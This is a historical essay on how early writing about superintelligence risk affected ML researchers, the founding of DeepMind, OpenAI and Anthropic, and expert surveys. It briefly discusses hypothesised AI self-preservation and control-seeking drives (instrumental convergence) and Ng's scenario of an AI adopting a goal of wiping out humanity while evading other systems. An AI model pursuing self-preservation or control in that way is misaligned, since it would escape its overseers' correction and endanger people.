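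In March 2016 AAAI sent a survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it selects for long records of important work in AI. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that the survey had only one question, which gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September, in an article arguing that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

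Some fellows added comments, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reprinted a few. One called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and was tempted to compare him to Donald Trump. Others thought that superintelligence would be very hard to build, including one who expected it to take centuries. The insult shows that at least one senior researcher had come to dislike Bostrom as well as disagree with him. The percentages can't show whether other fellows disliked him, because a person can admire his book and still expect superintelligence in 2060.

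Russell had answered the survey himself, choosing "more than 25 years", and was annoyed that Etzioni took this as a lack of concern. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Three-quarters of his respondents expected it to arrive eventually. Bostrom had asked highly cited AI researchers about danger, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Etzioni apologised for printing the comparison with Trump and agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

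Earlier that September, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) had published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, or AI100. As AI100 (2016) presented it, the panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", contrary to "the more fantastic predictions" in the popular press. The panel was responding to journalism, and because it ruled out only an imminent threat, its finding doesn't contradict Bostrom's claim. GeekWire nevertheless contrasted the finding with the worries of Hawking and Musk. Russell later objected to another sentence, about the absence of superhuman robots. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he expressed surprise that AI researchers themselves would claim such machines were impossible.

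These episodes reflect fewer independent judgements than they seem to. Horvitz started both the 2009 panel and the Stanford study. Five of the Stanford report's seventeen authors had served on the earlier panel, including Etzioni, and Brooks was another author. A fairly small circle of established scientists, who met one another on committees, produced most of the public scepticism. They certainly had influence, but their repeated statements to the press are weak evidence of what thousands of less famous ML researchers thought.

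### What ML researchers told Kaufman

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer in the effective altruism movement, spent most of July 2017 trying to decide how seriously to take the risk from superintelligence, and talked to less prominent ML researchers as part of this. Many did not know that anyone was trying to reduce the risk, so the early writing had neither attracted nor repelled them. Those who did know mainly associated the effort with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI.

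The researcher who called Yudkowsky's web page the work of a crank had a strongly negative opinion of him, and extended it to everything that seemed connected with him, including effective altruism. The page, "So you want to be a seed AI programmer", was a guide for people who hoped to help build a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky wrote that a doctorate in AI "would be negatively useful", though he would not hold it against an applicant forever. He expected fierce competition for the few places open to "nongeniuses", and said he had written much of the page to scare people away. Kaufman at first thought the page was somebody else's parody of Yudkowsky.

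Yudkowsky was 24 when he wrote the page in 2003. The same researcher reacted just as badly to Yudkowsky's paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", published in 2007. The best-documented case of an ML researcher being repelled therefore rests on two works that predate the 2008–2014 writing. They still affected how people received the later work, because anyone who read the Sequences and looked up Yudkowsky could find them. Kaufman asked Yudkowsky whether he would retract the 2003 page or saw it more as a scientist sees an old paper that the field has moved past. Yudkowsky skimmed it and said it was more like the old paper.

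Kaufman's summary, *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), reported a more technical complaint from other researchers. They were generally negative about MIRI's programme, which tried to work out mathematically how an ideal AI should reason before anyone built one, and doubted that theory could make progress without contact with real systems. Michael Littman, an ML professor at Brown University, worried that people concerned about AI risk were reaching conclusions that agreed with one another but that nobody was testing in the world. He argued that this was probably not progress, since no one could tell whether it was.

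In an early progress report, *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), Kaufman also wrote that most ML researchers thought AGI was too far away. They saw practical safety research as good ML but doubted it would do much about superintelligence, because nobody could know what AGI would be like. If he was right, most of the field had a reason for staying out that was unrelated to Yudkowsky's manner. A week later, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017), he wrote that he had been wrong to treat distance as the main difference between researchers who thought useful work was possible and those who did not. Distance was a common reason, but people with similar forecasts still disagreed about what anyone could do now.

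By September, Kaufman was worried that negative views of MIRI's work and of Musk's recent comments could grow into "a strong division" between ML and AI safety. His sources don't show how much each was to blame. He didn't say how many ML researchers he spoke to, and the people he thanked by name include Christiano, Krakovna and others who already worked on safety. His conversations do show that some ML researchers were put off, and that ignorance and technical doubts were also common.

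### How the writing could repel

Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, argues that outsiders who press scientists to change their work can make things worse than if they had done nothing. For example, some people believe that a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more flag burning, by turning it into a protest. Baum distinguishes extrinsic measures, such as rules and incentives imposed on AI researchers from outside, from intrinsic measures, which lead researchers to want safe designs themselves. He recommends respected messengers, and messages that make beneficial AI attractive to the people who build it. Little research existed on how AI researchers react to such efforts, so he relied on examples from other areas, such as environmental protection. His paper offers plausible explanations for a bad reception but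 does not measure whether one occurred.

Most of the early writers were poor messengers by Baum's standard. Yudkowsky has no university degree, Bostrom is a philosopher and Barrat makes films. A researcher with fifty unread papers may reasonably use an author's training to decide what to skip, and the public critics encouraged this. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018) quotes a press report of an event where Etzioni attacked a talk by the writer Sam Harris. Etzioni said that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument". He had argued with Russell in print less than two years before, so he knew that at least one leading AI scientist disagreed. The early writers' lack of credentials may explain why researchers did not read them, but it is a weak reason to keep rejecting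 the argument once Russell was making it.

Scorn for academics is a separate problem from lacking a doctorate. The 2003 page is the clearest example. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter was politer, though its remark about alchemists could still offend an ML researcher. The ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt has also criticised Yudkowsky's style. Insults probably do the most harm with undecided readers, because people who already think the argument is nonsense have little interest to lose. An editor could have removed the scorn more easily than the other problems.

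The lack of a problem that ML researchers could start on was a more serious obstacle. They usually make progress by agreeing on a task and a way to score it, often with a shared data set, and then competing to raise the score. A doctoral student who finished *Superintelligence* in the autumn of 2014 and accepted every argument in it would have had no data set on which to show that one method was safer than another, no earlier result to beat, and probably no supervisor who could judge the work. MIRI offered mathematical questions, but these suited a logician better than someone who trained image classifiers.

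Both Ng and Littman raised this objection, and a change of tone would not have answered it. A courteous book by a famous professor would still have left the same student without a research problem to work on. Aaronson's history supports this, because he moved closer to the subject when he saw research papers with problems he could imagine working on. Some researchers who seem to have been put off may therefore have sensibly decided to wait for such problems.

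The early writing also contained the accusation that ML researchers might kill everyone, including their own children, if they succeeded at their work. Anyone who accepted this had to change topic or carry on and feel guilty, while rejecting it required no sacrifice and would win the approval of most colleagues. Researchers therefore had a motive to find the argument weak, however politely an author put it. Dafoe and Russell tried to soften the accusation by comparing AI safety to the work of nuclear engineers who study meltdowns, since nobody thinks those engineers are attacking nuclear power.

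This explanation is easy to abuse, because it lets a writer attribute any disagreement to the reader's self-interest. Critics can also use it against the people giving the warnings. In late 2023, Ng said in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that non-profits had a financial incentive to create phantoms so that they could raise money to fight them. Motives on either side do not settle whether the argument is sound, but they do suggest that a warning from inside the profession would have met less resistance, since a fellow ML researcher has the same career to lose.

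One bad impression could spread by association. A single web page led Kaufman's interviewee to distrust a whole movement, though most of its members had never read the page and many worked on global poverty. Researchers could likewise associate a careful paper on AI goals with Musk's talk of a demon or Kurzweil's predictions. Kaufman feared that ML researchers would come to think of safety as something that "cranks" do, a worry he based on the histories of cryonics and nanotechnology. In July 2017 he thought the outcome was still open, and he concluded that AI safety should grow mainly inside ML.

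Part of the stigma came from an older taboo on discussing human-level AI, though the early writers may have deepened researchers' existing aversion to the subject. In 2022 many ML researchers still regarded superintelligence as science fiction, and were happier to discuss safety when it meant making systems reliable.

### Sceptics who would never have joined

A defender of the early writing can reply that Ng, Brooks, LeCun and Etzioni were never likely recruits. By 2014 each led a company or a large research group and had a programme of his own. The people who did change direction were mostly students. If no book could have persuaded Brooks to leave robotics, his annoyance did not directly lose AI safety a recruit.

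LeCun's later views support this reply. In 2015 he granted that there was some risk, but he seems to have become more sceptical since. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites him as someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. Russell, Bengio and others had made the case for concern in respectable terms by then, so the manner of the early writing is an unlikely reason for his present view.

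Ng later reached the same conclusion by a different argument. In 2015 he had said that the danger was hundreds or thousands of years away. In his Senate statement eight years later, he considered the next hundred years and multiplied three guesses. He gave a 0.1 per cent chance that a leading AI would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, a 1 per cent chance that other AI systems would fail to notice or stop it, and a 1 per cent chance that it would gain the means. The product is one in ten million. Ng presented this as an illustration, and raising each guess tenfold would raise the result a thousandfold, to one in ten thousand. Since he kept his conclusion when his argument changed, he probably did not hold it because a blogger had been rude.

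The reply is that senior sceptics matter because students depend on them. A doctoral student usually works on whatever the supervisor has funding for, and needs the supervisor's letter to get the next job. In 2015 the student might also have hoped to work at Baidu under Ng, at Facebook under LeCun or at Etzioni's institute. A student who had just heard one of these three men laugh at the subject had good reason not to bring it up in an interview. On this view, the early writing could have provoked senior researchers and so lost recruits who had never read it.

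This is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. Students who joined AI safety have often told their stories, while those who hid an interest and then dropped it have had no reason to. Kaufman let his interviewees choose whether to be named, be anonymous or have no account published. Several spoke to him anonymously, and one withdrew after several exchanges with him about a draft. He did not say that any of them were students. He also gave no reasons for their choices, so it is unclear whether they feared their colleagues, the safety advocates or being misquoted.

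Students also had other places to work on AI safety. The article that reported Ng's remark about Mars also mentioned DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google. Leike and Krakovna found jobs at DeepMind, and Shah found a place with Russell at Berkeley. A student with a sceptical supervisor and no contact with these few groups was much worse off, and such students would be the most likely to be missing from the record.

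In 2023, Ng told the senators that talk of extinction was discouraging some students from entering AI at all, because they did not want to contribute to the end of humanity. He gave no numbers, and he was talking about that year's warnings rather than those of 2008 to 2014. But if the early writing had the same effect, AI safety lost future ML researchers who already agreed that the problem was serious.

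## The case that it recruited people to build advanced AI

Talk of extinction can draw people into AI, although Ng told the senators that it was driving students out. An ambitious reader of *Superintelligence* may notice the power of the machines it describes more than the danger, and decide that nothing else is as worth building. On this view, the early writing recruited plenty of able people, but many of them went to work on building AGI rather than on making it safe.

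Such readers may still take the danger seriously. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* history based on more than 80 interviews, reports that DeepMind's three founders thought their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. One of them, Mustafa Suleyman, saw no contradiction between recognising the risks and building the technology, because he wanted to reduce its harms without giving up its benefits. Someone who expects AGI to arrive whatever happens can even treat the danger as a reason to build it before somebody careless does.

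### Altman's statement

On 3 February 2023 Altman, then running OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post.

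Altman was giving Yudkowsky credit for the existence of companies such as OpenAI, which Yudkowsky thought were likely to kill everyone. The post may have been partly a joke at Yudkowsky's expense. Still, Altman is a better source than any historian on why he started OpenAI.

Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had written that he could not remember ever meeting Altman. If they had not met, any influence he had on Altman came through his writing or through other people. Several of the other founders and investors discussed here knew him personally, which makes the effect of the writing harder to isolate.

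Altman did not say who else he meant by "us". A 2025 *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky, reprinted by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*, gives the claim some support. Its reporter routinely meets employees of top AI companies who admit that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* inspired their choice of career. Yudkowsky began this fan fiction in 2010 to teach readers the ideas of the Sequences. The reporter does not say how many of these employees are ML researchers, or how many work on safety.

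It is odd that Yudkowsky should get the credit, since Kurzweil had been promising superintelligence to a large public for years. Zack Davis, a long-time member of the rationality community, offered Metz an explanation in an August 2025 email, which Davis later published in *Conversation Among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*. Davis said that Kurzweil's visions of immortality reminded people of religion, whereas the Sequences argued from probability in a way that Silicon Valley's engineers found credible. Michael Vassar, who once ran the Singularity Institute, thought that Yudkowsky's reputation had grown much faster than any record of correct predictions, because the demand for apocalyptic warnings had grown. If Davis is right, Yudkowsky's style worked well on the people who start and staff technology companies, even though it failed with many academic scientists.

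### How DeepMind found its first investor

The best documented of Altman's claims is that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding. Several accounts agree on the outline, but they describe talks and introductions more than reading, and some of the relationships began before the early writing.

One of these relationships involved Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder. Hagey writes in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, an excerpt from a 2025 book about Altman, that the people Yudkowsky inspired include a DeepMind co-founder, presumably Legg. Legg did his doctorate with Hutter, who later supervised Leike, and finished his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008. Since a thesis takes years, he had probably chosen the subject before Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences. The thesis proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence and, according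 to TEDAI's *Shane Legg*, won him a Singularity Institute research prize.

Yudkowsky's connection with the venture capitalist Peter Thiel also predates 2008. Thiel gave money to the Singularity Institute, and in 2006 he, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit at Stanford.

In 2010 Legg, Suleyman and Demis Hassabis were looking for money to build AGI. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists talks by Legg on universal measures of intelligence and by Hassabis on combining neuroscience and machine learning as a new approach to AGI. Yudkowsky also spoke. According to Millicosm's *Book Review: The Infinity Machine* (2026), which covers Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel.

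Hassabis spoke with Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house. He told Metz and colleagues that he had been preparing for the meeting for a year. He knew that Thiel loved chess, and he had once been the world's second-best player under 14, so he planned to use the game to get Thiel's attention. Thiel and his firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) in DeepMind, and Thiel became its first major investor.

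A founder who spent a year preparing to meet Thiel would probably have found another way to reach him. Thiel's firm also had other reasons to invest. In Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a podcast summary, Mallaby gives much of the credit to Luke Nosek, one of Thiel's partners, who championed the investment when most people considered AI a dead end. Thiel encouraged his partners to make bets that others rejected. According to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, Thiel had declined to invest further by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Contrarian investing would explain these decisions without any belief in an intelligence explosion. Hagey, however, thinks that Yudkowsky profoundly influenced Thiel's early investments in AI.

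Hassabis did not need Yudkowsky to interest him in AGI. He had written AI for video games, founded a games studio, and taken a doctorate in neuroscience because he doubted that hand-written rules would ever produce powerful AI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". In 2010, Hassabis took investors a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else (McDowell 2026, reporting a conversation at Stanford). He recalled that it confused people. The plan as stated did not indicate that AI might be dangerous.

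Altman was therefore right that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded. But Yudkowsky helped mainly by knowing both Legg and Thiel, and he could have introduced them without having written any blog posts. The Sequences may have played a small, indirect part by bringing the institute some of the attention that kept the Summit going.

### Jaan Tallinn's two kinds of investment

The influence of a text is clearer in the case of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. In 2009 a lawsuit between Skype's founders and its new owners interrupted his work there. He told Edge that he was looking for other important things to do when he came across Yudkowsky's writings. He was impressed by the argument that AI would not necessarily turn out well by default, so people would have to work to make it safe. He met Yudkowsky the same year and began giving money to organisations concerned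 with existential risks (threats to humanity's survival).

Tallinn also invested in DeepMind. Some accounts name him and Thiel as the company's original funders, and Tallinn has corrected one of these accounts in an online comment. He took no part in the first round, but his fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Metz and colleagues report that Google bought DeepMind for $650 million, while Alexander cited $400 million in 2014. At the higher price, Tallinn's stake was worth about $6.5 million, more than six times what MIRI then spent in a year.

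Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. He also helped Krakovna and others found the Future of Life Institute. He described his contribution as putting the arguments in his own words and lending them the credibility he had earned in technology. He accepted that such arguments tended to attract cranks, especially at first, but thought it very dangerous to dismiss serious scientific analysis along with the cranks.

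Reading Yudkowsky thus led one wealthy man to pay for AI safety work, and probably also to back a company that was building AGI. He was not an ML researcher, but his spending on both affected the jobs available to ML researchers. Other people worried about AI also funded an organization that was building it. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell, directed $30 million to OpenAI.

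### *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI

Musk and Altman both publicly recommended *Superintelligence* before they and others founded OpenAI in late 2015. Bostrom's argument could therefore have influenced their decision to found it, but the recommendations don't show that it did.

Musk had heard the argument in conversation about two years before Bostrom's book came out. In about 2012 he had lunch with Hassabis at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and explained his plan to settle Mars as an escape from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of that danger, and he soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

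Musk's reasons for starting a competitor were partly personal. He tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, but it chose Google. At his birthday party in July 2015, he argued late into the night with Larry Page, Google's chief executive. Page expected that people would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best one won. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, and Musk later called the insult "the last straw". The plan for OpenAI came out of a dinner he had a few weeks later with Altman and several researchers.

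The two men would not have fallen out over superintelligence if they had never thought about it, and the early writing helped to spread the idea. Hurt pride may explain the rest of the quarrel, which looks like an ordinary feud between rich men and which the LessWrong reviewer's readers joked about in those terms.

Hagey reports that Thiel's complaints about technological stagnation had pushed Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, towards ambitious technologies such as AI, and that the two men's conversations about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea of OpenAI. Yudkowsky played an indirect role, because he had helped DeepMind's founders meet Thiel, whose reports of their success helped persuade Altman to compete with them.

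Altman gave a simpler reason for founding OpenAI in a blog post almost nine years after it began. The founders believed that AGI was possible and might be the most important technology in human history, and they wanted to build it and make it broadly beneficial. Altman could have got this belief from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but by 2015 the progress of neural networks was also a reason to hold it.

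Altman then needed ML researchers, and he pursued the most important of them, Ilya Sutskever, in person. Sutskever had helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition system that showed in 2012 what large neural networks could do. Dyos (2025), in *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder*, repeats Altman's recollection that people were afraid to talk to Altman in 2014 because he wanted to start an AGI effort. Altman followed Sutskever around a conference, caught him in a hallway and pitched the idea, and they arranged to have dinner. Altman recruited Sutskever through persistence, whether or not Sutskever had read the writing on superintelligence.

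The claim that Yudkowsky was critical to OpenAI thus depends largely on Altman's word. The DT Next profile and The Spectator's review *The end is nigh* both repeat it, but they are quoting Altman. The early writing plausibly made the founders readier to think about AGI. It is much less certain that they would have done nothing without it, since Musk wanted a rival to Google and Altman wanted an ambitious project.

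### A loss or a gain for safety

By Yudkowsky's own standard, what Altman complimented him for was harmful. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* in 2025 that all the AI companies should be shut down. He considered OpenAI's management "noticeably worse than the pack" and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but he didn't think the difference would save anyone. If building superintelligence with present methods would kill everybody, no safety team can make up for the harm of helping to start two of the leading companies.

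People who are less certain of disaster can still count the companies as a loss, because the safeguards their founders wanted did not last. When Google and Facebook both tried to buy DeepMind, the founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google. Few founders turn down a larger payment over a risk that their colleagues think imaginary, so they evidently took the danger seriously. (According to the LessWrong reviewer, Hassabis also had doubts about Mark Zuckerberg, who did not seem to think AI more important than virtual reality.)

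Musk hosted the ethics board's first meeting at SpaceX in August 2015. He co-founded OpenAI within months, and Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed by guests who had listened to his plans. Hassabis had hoped that the best scientists would build AGI together in one careful project, and a second company made that much harder. In 2026 Millicosm's reviewer judged the oversight plan "a complete failure", because the ethics board no longer exists and Google, which has fully absorbed DeepMind, sells military technology to the government. Another review of Mallaby's book, The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know*, adds OpenAI's non-profit board to a list of failed attempts at control.

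Hassabis seems to agree with part of this criticism. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) reports that Hassabis told Mallaby he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward, because competition with China made it hard for anyone to slow down alone. The LessWrong reviewer was not convinced, arguing that much of Mallaby's own evidence suggests Musk and Altman started the race for reasons unrelated to China.

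The early writing may have contributed to the race in another way. Bostrom meant his account of a sudden leap to superintelligence as a warning, but a reader who accepts it has a strong reason to want to build superintelligence first and to fear anyone else who might. Musk's distrust of Page fits this pattern, although Musk might have distrusted a competitor anyway.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders argue that without him, other people would have started similar companies a few years later with less concern for safety, or AGI would have come from finance or a large technology company that had never considered the risk. On this view, his influence hardly changed whether anyone would build AGI, but it meant that the people who tried cared more about safety. Similarly, Tallinn told Edge that after several years of contact with AI companies, he had become much calmer because he knew the people developing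 AI to be well-meaning.

The best evidence for this view comes from safety researchers. The companies created safety jobs of a kind that hardly existed in 2012, including Leike's and Krakovna's at DeepMind. Legg, who knew the arguments before he co-founded DeepMind, leads its Technical AGI Safety team, according to TEDAI. The companies could also offer researchers real systems to experiment on, which MIRI could not. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, the two companies that Altman credited partly to Yudkowsky, worked together on the backflip experiment.

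The value of these teams depends on whether their research can succeed. In 2025, the *New York Times* reporter asked Yudkowsky whether progress in understanding how AI models work internally had changed his mind. He answered that nothing in 25 years had undermined the underlying theory, and compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had cast doubt on rocks falling off cliffs. Someone who thinks such research could reduce the danger, as the reporter did, will count the jobs on these teams as a benefit.

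Most of the ordinary ML researchers at the AGI companies would have worked on ML anyway, because large companies were already competing for them. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students auctioned themselves. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. Google and Baidu wanted better products and would have valued the researchers without any theory of superintelligence. If a new AGI company hires 100 ML researchers and 90 of them would otherwise have done similar work at Google or Baidu, it has added ten people to the field.

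Worry about AI does not always change what an ML researcher does. Mallaby recounts that Hinton told Bostrom he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Someone with that motive did not need to read a blog or a book to become interested in AI.

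The early writing therefore probably had more effect on who owned and led the AGI companies than on how many ML researchers worked on AI. It does not appear to have diverted any of the founders or investors in these histories from a career in safety research. If it did harm, it did so mostly by speeding up progress and making the race more dangerous, rather than by reducing the number of safety researchers.

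Anthropic is hard to count as a gain for either AI safety or AI development, because safety concerns led a group of capable researchers to leave one AGI company and start another. Dario Amodei, an ML researcher with ties to effective altruism, led OpenAI's work on large language models but thought its deal with Microsoft was making the company too commercial. According to Metz and colleagues, he and others tried to have the board remove Altman, failed, and left. In 2021 about 15 of them founded Anthropic to build AI under much tighter controls. Two years later it accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

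## The case that it made little difference

The view that the early writing made little difference to recruitment starts from the fact that most ML researchers had never met the writers, and many had never read them. The founders and investors behind the AGI companies, by contrast, often knew the writers personally. On this view, ML researchers who came to worry about AI did so because the systems became impressive and because colleagues they respected began to worry, and they would have changed their minds at about the same time if Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written nothing.

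Some evidence suggests that few researchers had read the texts. Many of those Kaufman spoke to in 2017 did not know that anybody was trying to reduce the risk, and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, had reported something similar in 2014. The fullest record from the period comes from Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu and began emailing questions to AI researchers in 2011.

### Kruel's emails

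AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees and suggests that Kruel probably finished in 2012, though *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the last interviews to 2013. AI Impacts could use predictions from 27 of the interviewees, and it classed 10 of them as AGI researchers and 13 as other AI researchers. The list in *Interview series on risks from AI* also includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman. Only some of the interviewees worked on ML. Littman studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on neural networks. Several others, including Hector Levesque and Donald Loveland, belonged to an older tradition that gives computers explicit knowledge and rules of logic.

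AI researchers in general probably knew less about the early writing than the experts Kruel interviewed. He told LessWrong's readers that he was writing to anyone famous, to anyone they suggested, and to people he found by searching for terms such as AIXI, the mathematical model that had attracted Leike. Someone who worked on AIXI was much more likely than the average ML researcher to have heard of the Singularity Institute. Most of the people Kruel wrote to had not replied by June 2011, and one who later declined explained that he was "a roboticist and not a futurist".

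In the email, Kruel said he was not a journalist or an academic and was interviewing informally for a community blog. He asked when AI would be roughly as good as people at science and programming, whether it might then improve itself very quickly, and how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. Some versions also asked how aware researchers were of the risk. His standard questions did not include whether the researchers had read Yudkowsky, Omohundro or Bostrom, so the evidence on this comes from their passing remarks.

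A few researchers clearly knew the early writing. One, whom Kruel quotes anonymously in the comments on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, knew about LessWrong, the Singularity Institute and Yudkowsky, and was surprised that none of the questions mentioned paperclips. Another, in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, considered the institute's people thoughtful and highly intelligent but naive about how human thinking works. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, looked at LessWrong and called its goals extremely important. He recommended an article by Omohundro, but worried that such blogs mostly reached people who already agreed with them.

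Others had met the subject elsewhere. Alan Bundy, a professor of AI, knew what Kruel called the "standard worry" from public debates with Kevin Warwick, who had popularised it. When asked about dates, Michael Dyer referred Kruel to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman complained that after every demonstration of a learning robot someone asked whether it was the first step towards Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He found that the question ended any useful discussion of the research.

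Several of the researchers' answers suggest that they had not come across the central arguments. Pat Hayes put the chance of extinction at zero and called the idea ludicrous, partly because a machine would have no feelings towards people, friendly or unfriendly, but the hypothetical paperclip maker is dangerous without any such feelings. William Uther thought an off switch would usually be a very simple solution to a Skynet, the assumption that Omohundro meant his chess robot example to challenge. One LessWrong reader concluded that the researchers did not know Omohundro's paper. Kruel, who had read it and found it unconvincing, doubted that it would have changed their minds.

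Schmidhuber's answers give some support to Kruel's doubt. He thought it quite likely that, at some point in the next few decades, an AI would improve itself to a vastly superhuman level within hours or days, and said that some of his own work was almost there. He also thought that attempts to ensure people built only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He accepted the intelligence explosion, the idea that many of his colleagues found hardest to believe, but this did not lead him to safety research. Asked how aware the field was, he said that some researchers were interested but most did not think the subject relevant yet.

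Kruel's email may have been some recipients' introduction to the vocabulary of the early writing, and that vocabulary was poorly received. At first he asked about making AI "provably friendly". Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, replied that nobody had asked the Wright brothers to prove aeroplanes safe before building one. J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on machine ethics, compared the idea to demanding proof from a baby's DNA that the baby would never sin. Littman pointed out that people are not provably friendly to one another. Kruel later dropped the phrase and asked how important it was to research the risks. By then, a reader of the Schmidhuber interview had warned him that a short email from a layman was a poor way to introduce scientists to the subject, especially with Bostrom's book on the way. Another, commenting on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, feared that the questions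 would make researchers "less receptive to serious arguments".

The interviewees' forecasts count against the idea that researchers were simply waiting for human-level AI to look close. Twenty of them gave full sets of dates, and AI Impacts reports a median of 2035 for an even chance of human-level AI. Yet most of the interviewees seem to have found human extinction implausible. The AGI researchers among them may have made the median earlier, but at least some interviewees expected human-level AI within their own careers and were not alarmed.

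### Field's survey

Much of the early vocabulary was still unfamiliar more than a decade later. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people in AI and received 111 replies. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest ML conferences, and about 100 were doctoral students. Of the respondents who described their work, two-thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and 9 per cent worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

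Field asked people how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary ML. The table shows the percentage who had never heard of each idea or had only heard its name.

| Idea | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem (getting AI to pursue human values and interests) | 33 | 30 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58 | 63 |
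| Instrumental convergence | 63 | 70 |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77 | 80 |
| Empirical risk minimisation (an ML idea) | 43 | 26 |
| Markov random fields (an ML idea) | 41 | 44 |

In the results, 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it, and 63 per cent knew at most the name, so the other 16 per cent knew a little. The abstract gives the impression that only 21 per cent had heard of it.

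These numbers do not directly measure who had read the early texts. ML is a field of specialists, and 44 per cent of the academics did not know about Markov random fields either. "Scalable oversight", a term from later and more technical safety research, was only slightly better known than "instrumental convergence". People can also hold an idea without knowing its name, and 51 per cent of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly what Omohundro had argued.

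Field's most useful result for the "little difference" view is that 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence reasonably well. So at least 56 per cent of respondents supported concern without knowing much about one of the three main ideas in the early writing. Their concern was often mild, since 43 per cent of respondents also thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Still, most of them had reached it by some route other than close study of Bostrom or Omohundro.

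ML researchers had heard of safety in a broader sense. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two leading ML conferences in 2019, describing AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Only 3 per cent said they were hearing of the concept for the first time, and 15 per cent called themselves very familiar with it. A researcher could learn about this kind of safety from ordinary engineering problems without reading the superintelligence writing.

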